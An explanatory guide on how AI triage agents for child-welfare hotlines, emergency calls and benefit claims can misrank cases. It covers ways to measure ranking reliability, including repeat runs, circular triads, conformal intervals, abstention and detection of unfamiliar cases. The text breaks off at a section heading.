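# How an AI triage agent should act when its case ranking might be wrong

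## What a triage agent decides and how its ranking goes wrong

Triage means sorting cases by urgency when more arrive than staff can handle at once. In a hospital emergency department, for example, a nurse judges who should see a doctor now and who can wait. Public services do the same with reports of child abuse, emergency calls and claims for help with rent. A triage agent is an AI system that does this sorting. It gives each case a score, which is an estimate of its urgency, and the scores determine each case's rank, or place in the queue. Many services also group cases into bands, such as "immediate" and "within a week".

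A triage agent can under-triage a case, giving it less urgency than it needs, or over-triage it, giving it more. People make both errors too. They are awkward in an AI system because the agent gives every case a position, even when it has almost no grounds for putting one report 20th and another 21st, and every position in the finished list looks equally certain.

### Three queues

A child-welfare hotline takes reports from teachers, doctors, police, relatives and neighbours who think that someone is mistreating a child. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how this works in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the statute defines it. For the other reports, which mainly allege neglect, a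 call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor makes the final decision. The study covers nearly 80,000 of these other reports from 2010 to 2019, and the county investigated 44% of them. Since August 2016, screeners have also had a score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from public records on the people in the report.

Allegheny's screeners make a yes-or-no decision with a score attached. New York City has something closer to a true queue, but only after an investigation has opened. The city's child-welfare agency carries out about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality-assurance unit has time to review about 3,000 of them. According to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), a model ranks the open investigations by the likelihood of severe harm to a child, and the unit reviews those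 at the top.

Under-triage on a child welfare hotline can leave a child in danger. Focal News' *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* (2026) found that Kentucky officials dismissed thousands of reports as not meeting the criteria for investigation, and that dozens of children who had been the subject of such a report later died or nearly died. Officials made those decisions, not an AI system, and the count does not show how many of the children an investigation would have protected.

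Over-triage puts families through investigations they didn't need. In Allegheny County an investigator visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, may collect medical information, and has up to 60 days to finish. Most investigations in the US do not end in a finding of maltreatment. *When Help Comes Home, Part 4* (Project Milk Carton, 2026), a newsletter that draws on federal figures, puts the share of children in accepted reports who are found to be victims at about one in six. A report can justify a visit and still turn out to be unfounded, so the other five cases weren't necessarily mistakes. But the investigation still burdens those families, and it can also count against them later. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), a sharply critical account, points out that the city's original model counted a family's past contact with the agency as a risk factor even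 when the agency had found nothing, so one needless investigation could raise the family's score the next time.

In emergency dispatch, a call taker questions the caller and ranks the call by choosing a priority band, then a dispatcher sends a crew. If the band is too low, a patient with a failing heart waits behind someone with a sprained wrist. Ranking the sprained wrist too high sends an ambulance to that patient, and the next caller may then have no crew nearby. Because minutes count, even being fifth instead of first may decide a patient's outcome.

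A benefits office ranks claims or claimants. The same New York City disclosure gives a small example, a set of 100 housing vouchers for families receiving preventive services from the child-welfare agency. A model ranks those families by the estimated chance that they will apply for a homeless shelter within 12 months. A service provider then meets the family to assess its housing needs and offers vouchers based on that meeting. The ranking is only one of several ways the agency finds eligible families. Under-triage here means that a family may lose its home without being considered for a voucher. Over-triage harms only some other family further down the list, whereas in the child-welfare case part of the harm falls on the family that the agent moves up.

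### Scoring tools and agents

The systems in Allegheny County and New York are scoring tools. They take fixed fields from a database, such as earlier reports or time in foster care, and put them through a formula that the developers fitted to past cases. A person still takes the call, hears the story and makes the decision. Such tools have existed for a decade or more. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey in which 26 US states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare and 11 were using it. Los Angeles County, Illinois and Oregon have dropped their programmes.

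Newer agents run on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Besides returning a number, they can read a free-text report or talk to a caller, ask follow-up questions, divert the case to a service outside the main queue, or close it. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) describes a plan to use such an agent at Westcomm Regional Dispatch, with support for several languages and a phased start. Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) reports that other short-staffed centres already use AI for their non-emergency calls.

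These extra powers can make an agent's errors harder to catch. If a scoring tool wrongly ranks a report 90th, the report stays in the queue and someone may find it the next day, but if an agent wrongly closes a call, nobody will see it unless they go looking for it. An agent that questions callers also affects the evidence it uses to rank them. If it never asks whether the patient is breathing normally, the record won't contain the answer.

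Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported on 3 December that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency-communications staff. This is the best recent figure on how common triage agents are, but it covers AI of any kind and includes centres that are still only evaluating it. The respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Centres that already use AI for triage are probably far fewer than 42%. Staff shortages may explain the high interest. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* describes another survey, of 1,379 staff, in which 74% reported open positions and 58% reported difficulties in hiring.

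Some of the use may also be unknown to the public. Seattle's fire department analysed medical 911 calls with AI for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). There is much less information about benefits offices, and New York's voucher list is an older kind of scoring tool.

### How one error reaches other cases

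Imagine a hotline that receives 100 reports a day and has the staff to investigate 20 of them the same day. A triage agent ranks all 100, and the investigators take the top 20.

Suppose one report belongs 30th and the agent places it 15th. The reports that belong in places 15 to 29 each move down by one. Most are unaffected. The report that was 16th is now 17th and still gets its visit, and the one that was 25th was going to wait anyway. But the one that was 20th is now 21st and misses same-day investigation.

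An error in a ranking differs from an error on a single case mainly because it can harm a family whose own report was scored correctly. When a doctor misreads one X-ray, the harm stays with that patient. But when there is capacity to visit only the top 20 reports, each report wrongly ranked among them pushes another one out, so over-triage of one family is also under-triage of another. A supervisor who checked the displaced report's score might find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in another family's file. Likewise, if the agent wrongly drops a report from 5th to 40th, the report that was 21st moves into the top 20 and gets the visit that the dropped report should have had.

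Ranking errors therefore differ greatly in how much harm they do. Moving a report from 12th to 6th doesn't change who gets a visit today. Moving one from 21st to 20th swaps two families whose need is probably similar. The most harmful errors move a report far across the cutoff for a visit, and they can cause most of the total harm even if they are rare.

If the agent scores all 100 reports too high by the same amount, their order does not change, so the error does not harm the ranking. The same error would matter if staff used a fixed cut-off. In Allegheny County, investigation is the default when a report scores above 17 and involves at least one child aged 16 or under, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to decline it. Scores that ran two points too high would make investigation the default for many more families. A builder therefore has to know whether staff act on ranks or scores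 before deciding which errors to worry about.

### Five sources of error

Near-ties are the most common source of ranking errors. The original Allegheny scores ran from 1 to 20, each covering an equal share of cases ordered by predicted risk, so several reports in a day's batch of 100 would share a score. If six reports tie for places 18 to 23 in the running example, three families get a visit today and three do not, and their urgency doesn't determine which. This may not be an error, since equally urgent cases have no correct order, but it becomes one when staff treat the 20th case as clearly more urgent than the 21st.

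Random variation between runs is mostly a problem with language models. A language model normally picks each word partly by chance, so the same report can rank 17th in one run and 24th in the next, whereas a fitted formula always gives the same score for the same fields. Changes in wording or in the order of the reports can also shift the ranking, and researchers can measure how consistent such rankings are.

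A ranking can go wrong because the model's input is faulty or missing. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period in Allegheny County when live database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs. The scores screeners saw were usually right or close to right, but in some cases the error changed whether the report fell under the county's default to investigate. Records filled in by people can also have gaps. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compared a widely used risk form with caseworkers' written notes on the same families in 2,000 cases from Washington State. The form recorded "no risk" for home safety 31.5% of the time when the notes described an unsafe home. The same caseworker usually produced both, sometimes at different dates, so the comparison cannot show which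 was right. But a model given only the form would rank some families without the safety concerns described in the notes.

Unfamiliar cases are those unlike the data that developers used to build or test the agent. They can arise when policies change and, with them, the people who make reports. New York's agency retrained its severe-harm model on newer cases in 2025 because policy and practice had shifted. It also extended the model to families on a separate support track, whom the earlier version had excluded. In emergency calls, the caller's voice may be unfamiliar. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that a 2019 memo in Seattle warned of bias related to accents, disabilities and race, years before the fire department began using AI on live medical calls. A speech system trained on few speakers with a given accent may mishear words that mark a call as urgent.

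The wrong target is the hardest of the five problems to see, because every part of the system can be working as designed. The Allegheny tool predicts whether a court will order a child's removal from home within two years, but the hotline's concern is harm. Removal and harm overlap, but a child can suffer badly without ever coming before a court, and removal depends on what investigators notice and what a judge accepts. There are decent reasons to predict removal anyway. It is serious, and it leaves a clear record, while undiscovered harm leaves no record to learn from. The score also can't directly sway the investigators who later work on the case, because they don't see it.

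The ranking can also use the wrong timescale. Saxena and colleagues found that the Washington form is meant to assess the long-run chance of another report, but caseworkers use it to judge immediate danger. A queue that decides who gets a visit today should rank cases by immediate danger.

A model with a flawed target is not necessarily worse than what it replaced. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) describes an internal audit in New York. The audit concluded that the training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases", because the agency investigates some families at disproportionate rates. It also concluded that the model identified past cases that ended in harm better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as having a child under one year old. This counts in the model's favour, but the comparison includes only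 harm that the agency recorded, so it has some of the same biases as the training data.

### What confidence can reveal

An agent can attach a confidence to each judgment, for example 80% that a report belongs in today's top 20. These numbers are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the judgments given 90% confidence prove right, and likewise at every other level. The table shows ten invented reports from the hotline, with the verdict of an experienced panel that read each file afterwards.

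| Report | Agent's judgment | Confidence | Panel's verdict | Agent right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same day | 80% | Same day | Yes |
| B | Can wait | 80% | Can wait | Yes |
| C | Can wait | 80% | Can wait | Yes |
| D | Same day | 80% | Can wait | No |
| E | Can wait | 80% | Can wait | Yes |
| F | Same day | 60% | Same day | Yes |
| G | Can wait | 60% | Same day | No |
| H | Same day | 60% | Can wait | No |
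| I | Can wait | 60% | Can wait | Yes |
| J | Same day | 60% | Same day | Yes |

The agent was right on four of the five judgments it made at 80% confidence and three of the five it made at 60%, so on this evidence it is calibrated. If it had given 95% to all ten, it would have been badly overconfident, since it was right on only seven. Good confidence must also differ between cases. Giving 70% to all ten would have matched the results on average, but it would have been useless for deciding which reports to escalate (pass to a person for the decision). Ten cases are far too few to check calibration properly, since an agent that is truly right 80% of the time will get exactly four out of five only about 41% of the time.

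An agent's stated confidence reveals near-ties fairly well. If two reports have almost the same score, a sensible agent will give close to even odds on which is more urgent, so staff can see the doubt. Random variation also shows up if someone runs the ranking more than once and counts how often a report lands in the top 20.

Calibrated confidence helps much less when the input is bad. An empty field is at least visible, and the Allegheny tool showed no score for the 7.5% of reports on which it had too little information. A false zero is harder to notice, because a family whose records failed to load looks exactly like a family with no history, and the agent may be very confident that the case can wait. Unfamiliar cases are a problem because calibration comes from past results. An agent whose 90% confidence proved accurate on last year's reports has no such record for a kind of report it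 has never seen, though it will usually still produce a number.

An agent's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still mislead if it predicts the wrong outcome. If the agent gives families an 80% chance of losing a child to foster care and 80% of them do, its predictions will pass every check against actual removals. Detecting a gap between removal and the outcome the agent should predict requires comparing its scores with some other outcome. In a 2022 study cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues, Grimon and Mills used hospital admissions for child injuries as that comparison for a different child-welfare score.

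## Checking how far the order can be trusted

Outcomes such as hospital admissions and court rulings come months or years after a report, but a hotline has to decide the same day whether to act on the agent's list. The operator can run two checks with only the agent and the day's reports. One is to have the agent rank the reports twice and compare the lists, and the other is to ask it about pairs of reports and look for contradictions. Rank intervals and rules for leaving close pairs unordered give more detail, but someone has to set them up on other cases first.

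### Ranking the same cases twice

The usual measure of agreement between two lists is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of cases. A pair is concordant if both lists put the same case first, and discordant if they don't. For n cases there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (total pairs)

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical lists, −1 for a list and its reverse, and about 0 for unrelated lists. If two lists of five cases differ only in the order of two neighbours, nine of the ten pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so tau is 0.8.

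Two runs can order many pairs of reports differently and still have a high tau. The hotline's 100 reports make 4,950 pairs, and a tau of 0.9 would mean that about 250 of them changed order between runs. Tau also gives every pair the same weight. If the second run drops one report from 5th to 40th, only 35 pairs change order and tau is still 0.986, even though that family no longer gets a visit. The operator should therefore also count how many reports are in the top 20 in both runs.

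Repeating the ranking is worthwhile only if a language model does it, and it makes sense to also shuffle the reports between runs or, when comparing two reports, swap which comes first. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) describes a test in which models judged pairs of texts in both orders. As one would expect, they gave inconsistent judgments on pairs that people had ranked close together, but every model was also inconsistent on some pairs that people had ranked far apart.

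Recent models give fairly consistent advice when they assess one patient at a time. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared 150 pairs of repeated answers per model to questions about respiratory problems. The advice on urgency differed seriously in 1.3% of pairs from ChatGPT-5.5, 3.3% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 5.3% from Grok 4.1. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports rates of 3.3% to 13.3% across three models, but with 30 pairs per model, the highest rate represents only four pairs. A ranking has to separate many similar cases, so the order near the cutoff would probably change more often than this.

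### Counting contradictions

For the second check, the operator asks the agent which of two reports is more urgent, and repeats the question for many pairs. The agent may answer that A is more urgent than B, B more urgent than C, and C more urgent than A, which is called a circular triad. No order fits all three answers, so any list made from them must contradict at least one.

In 1940 the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith turned the count of circular triads into a score, the coefficient of consistency. If the agent has judged every pair, and w is the number of comparisons that a case wins, the number of circular triads is

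T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all cases

The first term counts every possible group of three cases. A group has a consistent order exactly when one case beats both of the others, and w(w − 1)/2 counts the groups in which a given case does so. The subtraction leaves the circular ones. The largest possible number, T-max, is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even, and

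coefficient of consistency = 1 − T/T-max

A coefficient of 1 means no contradictions, and 0 means as many as possible.

Suppose the true order of five cases is A, B, C, D, E, and the agent compares every pair, getting at most one of the ten comparisons wrong. The table shows how many comparisons each case wins.

| Case | No errors | Agent puts E before A | Agent puts C before B |
|---|---|---|---|
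| A | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circular triads | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Coefficient | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Reversing the judgment between the top case, A, and the bottom case, E, creates three circular triads, because A beats B, C and D, each of them beats E, and E beats A. Five cases can produce at most five such triads, so the coefficient is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Reversing the neighbours B and C creates none, because the agent's ten judgments then fit the order A, C, B, D, E, and the agent cannot detect the error from them.

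In this example the invisible error does more harm. If staff can visit two of the five families and choose those with the most wins, they still correctly visit A and B under the first error, but they visit A and C under the second.

The coefficient falls so far here only because the list is short. Among 100 reports, reversing the comparison between the top and bottom reports creates 98 circular triads out of a possible 41,650, and the coefficient stays at 0.998. For long lists, the coefficient is roughly 1 minus four times the share of all triads that are circular. An agent that decided each comparison by tossing a coin would make about a quarter of the triads circular and score close to 0.

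### Homeless households and emergency patients

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) reports repeat runs on records from a real queue: 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who sought homeless services in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. Each household had answered a questionnaire that the city's services use to calculate a vulnerability score. Because the records were confidential, the researchers used two open models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, which they ran on their own machines. For a random 40% of pairs, the model chose which household should get transitional housing, the scarcer and more intensive form of help. An algorithm then combined these choices into a full ranking. The researchers ran the procedure twice for each model.

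The two rankings from the same model had little in common. Their agreement, measured by Spearman's correlation (which also runs from −1 to 1), was between 0.13 and 0.25 for Llama and between 0.03 and 0.48 for DeepSeek, depending on the group. DeepSeek's 0.03 was for young people, and at that level the first list is practically no guide to the second. The answers that most influenced the order also changed between runs, and for some groups they included answers the household had left blank.

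Some of this instability may come from the random choice of pairs rather than the models' judgments. In a separate test, larger models judged ten pairs of households ten times each and mostly gave the same answer for a given pair. The rankings also had almost no correlation with the official scores (−0.20 to 0.22). This is weaker evidence against the models, because researchers have criticised those scores as biased and oversimplified, and the scores barely predicted which families and young people received intensive help.

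In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) repeated both checks on the same households and got far steadier lists. For single adults, Llama 3 8B had a correlation of 0.25 between runs in the first study and a tau of 0.90 in the second. The change of measure doesn't explain the increase, since tau is usually lower than Spearman's correlation on the same lists. The new prompt defined vulnerability as the chance of needing homeless services again within two years, asked for a short reason and allowed ties. The researchers had revised it repeatedly to get consistent answers, and they set the models to vary their wording very little. Because they made these changes together, we can't tell which one helped most, but an operator who edits the agent's prompt should run the check again.

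The 2026 study added emergency-department records from a Boston hospital, where triage nurses had given each patient one of five urgency levels. The researchers drew 500 patients from about 180,000 and asked three models which of two patients to see first. As before, each model judged 40% of the pairs, and the researchers ran everything twice. These are the results for families and for emergency patients:

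| Model | Families: coefficient | Families: tau | Emergency: coefficient | Emergency: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.815 | 0.885 | 0.839 | 0.896 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.793 | 0.930 | 0.819 | 0.897 |

Llama's answers contradicted each other least on all four datasets (the three homeless groups and the emergency patients), while Qwen had the highest tau on all four. Some of these leads mean very little. The three tau scores for emergency patients, for example, differ by only 0.002. The results for families are better evidence of a real trade-off between the two measures. All three models are small, at 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The method is worth copying, but the scores are a poor guide to how a current agent would perform.

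An agent can score well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. If it shuffled the cases at random and then answered every pairwise question according to that shuffle, it would never contradict itself, but its next list would be completely different. An agent that always returned the cases in alphabetical order would have a perfect tau even if its pairwise answers contradicted each other.

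The number of comparisons matters too. In the study's simulations, when the coefficient was 0.5, tau between runs was about 0.55 for lists of 20 cases and 0.79 for lists of 100. Each case in the longer list is in more comparisons, so more of the errors cancel out. Pokharel and colleagues therefore recommend starting with about 30 cases and judging all 435 pairs. If the coefficient is low, the judgments themselves are the problem, and collecting more won't remove the contradictions. If the coefficient is high but tau is low, the agent needs to make more comparisons. They don't say how low is too low, so an operator has to choose that threshold.

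The researchers also found that the share of circular triads stayed about the same as they added cases. In their simulation, where the judge mainly confuses near neighbours, the share falls towards zero as the list grows. They conclude that the models' errors are not mainly between near neighbours, which would be worrying because confusing very different cases does the most damage to a queue. But this inference seems weak, because they drew their shorter lists at random from the full one, and random subsets have the same share of circular triads on average, whatever their size. The simulated lists instead grew by adding cases further and further apart. The result does support starting with a small check, since a random 30 cases should give a fair estimate for the whole list.

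Researchers disagree on whether circular triads can show which of two models judges better. Qian and colleagues, in *Who can we trust?* (2026), found that models with more circular judgments had lower estimated reliability, with a correlation of about 0.9. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, however, the small model Gemma-3-4B contradicted itself far more often than GPT-5.4-nano but matched human rankings about as well. Counting circular triads is probably more useful for finding doubtful cases. In Gupta and Kumar's *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), which used four models to compare text summaries, the contradictions were few overall but clustered in certain documents. Repairing the rankings to remove them brought little improvement. A hotline could count the circular triads that each report belongs to and have a person read the reports with the most.

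### Rank intervals

An agent could say that a report ranks between 13th and 23rd instead of saying that it is 18th. Conformal prediction can make such ranges reliable without assuming anything about how the agent works. In its simplest form, someone collects cases with known answers and measures how far off the agent was on each. With 99 cases, the 90th smallest error becomes the margin for new cases. If the new cases come from the same mix as the old ones, a range with this margin will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time.

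A report's true rank depends on all the other reports in the queue, which makes the agent's ranking error hard to measure. Suppose an expert panel ranks 50 of the day's 100 reports. The panel's 10th report might be 15th or 25th in the full queue, depending on where the other 50 belong, so nobody can measure the agent's error on it exactly. Fermanian, Humbert and Blanchard (2025), in *Transductive Conformal Inference for Full Ranking*, solved this by working out a range of possible full ranks for each report the panel ranked and assuming the worst error within that range. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-informed Efficient Conformal Prediction for Full Ranking*, calculated how probable each full rank is, which made the rank intervals up to 36% shorter.

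Both methods assume that the ordered cases and the new ones are exchangeable, as if someone had drawn them all at random from one pile. The guarantee can fail when the incoming cases change. Both methods also need a panel whose order the operator is willing to treat as true.

For the hotline, an interval matters mainly if it crosses the top-20 cutoff. If each rank could be off by up to five places either way, only the ten reports ranked 16th to 25th are in doubt, and a supervisor could read those in a morning.

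Published intervals are much wider than this. Liao and colleagues tested their method with three ranking models on synthetic data and on data about recipes, chemical solubility and anime ratings, with a target of 90%. The intervals met the target, but their average length ranged from 27% to 82% of the list and was below half only on the synthetic data. At 55% of the list, the margin on the hotline would be about 27 places. No report would then be safely in the top 20, and the first 47 would all be in doubt. None of these datasets involves triage, so a good agent may do better, but an operator should check the length of the intervals before considering the guarantee.

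The guarantee also holds only on average across all cases. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) built 80% intervals for the quality scores of 50 AI agents in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*. The intervals contained the later score 80.4% of the time on average, but only 64.6% of the time for the 15 agents with the most disputed reputations. Setting a separate margin for that group raised its rate to 80.4% and made its intervals 22% wider. The paper gives two different counts of the agents in this group, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. A hotline could easily have the same problem with a rare type of report, so it should check each type separately where it has enough cases.

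### Leaving close pairs unordered

An agent can also decline to order two cases that are too close to call. Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank*, first posted in 2025, give a method that works with any ranking model that produces scores. The operator first decides what share of pairs the agent may leave unordered, for example 20%. The method then turns the two scores in each pair into a probability. Without ties, and with scores a and b, a common formula is

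probability that A belongs before B = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Scores of 2.0 and 1.8 give 55% confidence in the order, barely better than a coin toss, while 2.0 and −1.0 give 95%. The method uses a separate set of cases to find the confidence level that 20% of pairs fall below. The agent then leaves any pair below that level to a person. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if the share of pairs left to a person is fixed, it is best to leave the riskiest ones, provided that the agent's estimates of risk are right.

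The tests used four collections of search results and left between 1% and 30% of pairs unordered. Accuracy on the remaining pairs rose as the agent left out more, but leaving out pairs at random made no difference. The choice of uncertainty measure mattered, and entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, sometimes did worse than choosing pairs at random. The method assumes that a person can settle the pairs the agent leaves, and it does not check for unfamiliar cases.

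A budget of 20% would leave the hotline with 990 unordered pairs, far too many to read, but most of them don't affect today's visits. If only the reports ranked 16th to 25th are in doubt, the pairs that could change a visit are the 25 that compare one of the five reports above the cutoff with one of the five below it. The right budget also depends on how the harm from an error compares with the value of a reviewer's time.

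Close pairs may well cluster around the cutoff. Gao and colleagues used a different rule on their 50 AI agents, leaving a pair unordered when the interval for the difference between the two scores included zero. With 80% intervals, this left 31% of all pairs unordered, compared with 18% within the top ten and 52% among ranks 20 to 30, so the best agents were easier to tell apart than those further down. If urgency scores on a hotline follow the same pattern, the ranking will be least certain around the cutoff that staff have to set.

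### When the guarantee holds but tells staff little

A method can meet its target by giving vague answers. Adetunji (2026), in *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction*, tried to predict premature birth from recordings of electrical activity in the womb during 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended prematurely. For each pregnancy, the conformal method could answer "term", "preterm" or both, and "both" meant that a clinician should decide. The target was for 90% of the answers to include the true outcome.

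The result was 89.7%, almost exactly on target. But 72.7% of the answers were "both", which is always correct and gives a clinician no information. When the method gave a single outcome, it was right 62.4% of the time, which contributed only 17 percentage points of the 89.7%. The underlying model ranked pregnancies no better than chance. Given one premature and one full-term pregnancy, it gave the premature one the higher risk 49.3% of the time. Predicting a full-term birth every time would have been right for 87.3% of the pregnancies.

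Adetunji's method rightly sent most cases to a person when the model was useless. But the 89.7% could mislead if it is quoted alone. An operator offered a triage agent with a 90% guarantee should also ask how often it gives a definite answer and how often those answers are right. For rank intervals, the equivalent question is how many reports have an interval that crosses the cutoff.

### Consistent bias

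Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot detect a judge with a perfectly consistent bias. Suppose the agent ranks every report from one neighbourhood ten places too low. A second run will repeat the error, so tau will be high. The pairwise answers will fit the wrong order perfectly, so there will be no circular triads. The agent may also be very confident about the pairs it gets wrong, in which case it won't leave them for a person.

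Rank intervals can reveal such a bias only if the panel that supplied the reference order doesn't share it. Even then, averaging may hide the errors if few reports come from that neighbourhood. Comparing the agent with an existing score has a similar weakness. Studies have found racial bias in the St. Louis questionnaire score, so an agent that reproduced its order exactly would have reproduced that bias too.

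## Recognising cases unlike those the agent was built on

An agent can rank a report consistently and still have no basis for the ranking, because its developers had no data on similar reports. These unfamiliar cases are dangerous mainly because the agent's confidence often stays high.

### Why confidence stays high

A model that sorts cases learns the differences that separate its training examples, and training does not require it to learn anything else. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that can only tell cats from dogs. The model has to label a picture of an aeroplane "cat" or "dog", and it may do so with great confidence if the aeroplane happens to share a feature that separates the two. Its confidence reflects how strongly the picture's features favour one label over the other, not whether the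 picture shows either animal.

Suppose the hotline's agent has learned that urgent reports usually mention an injury, the police or earlier reports. A teacher then reports that two pupils have been eating sweets containing a drug new to the area. The report has none of the usual signs, so it resembles reports that could safely wait, and the agent may be 95% confident that this one can too.

Li and colleagues found the same problem in BART, a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It was right on 96.3% of familiar pairs. They set a confidence cutoff that 95% of familiar pairs would pass, then tried pairs from two other collections. Over 90% of those also passed, so the cutoff barely distinguished familiar pairs from unfamiliar ones. BART may still have judged many pairs from one of the collections correctly, because that collection uses the same task with different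 text. BART is small and old by the standards of 2026, but larger models and more data reduced the problem only slowly in the researchers' tests on images.

### Exchangeability

The guarantee behind conformal rank intervals holds only if old and new cases are exchangeable. According to *CLEAR* (2025), this means that their joint distribution stays the same when the cases are reordered, so one could not tell from the reports which were old and which were new.

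This is why the 90th smallest of 99 past errors can serve as the margin. If a new case's error is ranked with the 99 past errors from smallest to largest, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the margin.

A change in the mix of cases breaks this argument even if the agent and every type of report stay the same. Suppose the hotline's rank intervals contain the true rank for 95% of reports from schools and 70% of reports from neighbours. If 80% of reports come from schools, the average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, the guaranteed rate. If a publicity campaign then raises the neighbours' share to half, the average falls to 82.5%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this kind of failure, in which a harder type of case becomes more common. Calibration fails in the same way, because it is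 also an average over a particular mix of cases.

The fall can be far larger. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) built five models to detect kidney disease from the records of 400 patients in India. The models' answers were meant to include the correct diagnosis for 90% of patients. They did so for 80% to 98% of other patients from the same data, depending on the model, but for only 21% to 25% of 97 patients from a Boston hospital. One model gave a single definite answer for every Boston patient and was right for 23.7% of them. It would have scored the same by calling everyone ill, because 23.7% had the disease. This was a small and deliberately harsh test. Seven of the 24 data fields were missing from the Boston records, and Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian patients, most of whom were ill.

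Operators can use statistical tests to detect a change in the caseload, but the size of the change is a poor guide to how much less reliable the predictions have become. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight prediction tasks in supply-chain data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of predictions that included the correct answer fell by less than 1% on some tasks and by more than 70% on others. Standard tests detected a change on all eight, but the size of the measured change had almost no correlation with the size of the fall. A detected change is therefore a reason to check a sample of rankings by hand.

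### Leaving doubtful cases to a person after the inputs change

Even if the stated confidence is wrong, it might still be lower on the cases the agent gets wrong. Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, tested this with images from inside the digestive tract. They trained five neural networks to separate abnormal images from normal ones, using 837 images of a single resolution, and tested them on 5,909 images of other resolutions. They averaged the five probabilities and measured doubt by entropy,

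H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the average probability that the image is abnormal. H is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when p is 0% or 100%.

The networks' accuracy was 68.3% on all the images. It rose to 85.2% at 25% coverage, when they classified only the quarter of images with the lowest entropy and left the rest to an expert. The gain came mostly from clearly normal images. Among the images they kept, the networks recognised 98.5% of the normal ones but only 61.1% of the abnormal ones. These figures imply that nearly one in five of the confident "normal" verdicts was wrong. If a hotline agent with the same mix of cases and the same error rates decided 25 reports a day, it would mark about 19 as able to wait, and three or four of those would be urgent.

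The study also shows why recalibration isn't enough for a queue, which depends on the order of the cases. In an ordinary test, with training and test images drawn at random from the same pool, the networks' confidence differed from their accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average. After the change of resolution, the gap was 17.2 points. A correction fitted to some of the new images reduced it to 3.6 points but left the order as bad as before. Given one abnormal and one normal image, the networks gave the abnormal one the higher score 72.3% of the time, compared with 99.4% in the ordinary test. Some of this drop probably occurred because the networks tested after the change of resolution had far fewer training images than those in the ordinary test. Resolution is also only a rough stand-in for a different device or hospital.

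### Five causes

A case can be unfamiliar to the agent for different reasons, and the reason determines which check can find it and what staff should do. The examples in this table are invented.

| Cause | Child-welfare hotline | Emergency calls | Benefit claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kind of person or language | A family from another state has no local records | A caller speaks a language nobody tested the agent in | A claimant earns money only through delivery apps |
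| New kind of event | Children are eating sweets that contain a new drug | A chemical leak gives many callers the same odd symptoms | A flood makes hundreds of people homeless overnight |
| Change in law or policy | Teachers must start reporting long absences | Some calls must now go to a nurse line | The income limit changes |
| Broken data feed | Earlier reports load as zeros | Callers' locations stop arriving | Wage records are a month out of date |
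| Key facts missing | The report omits the child's age | The caller doesn't say whether the patient is breathing | The claim omits the eviction date |

A change in law or policy is particularly hard to detect from the cases themselves. A claim filed the day after the income limit changes looks just like one filed the day before, but the right decision may be different.

### Checking the inputs

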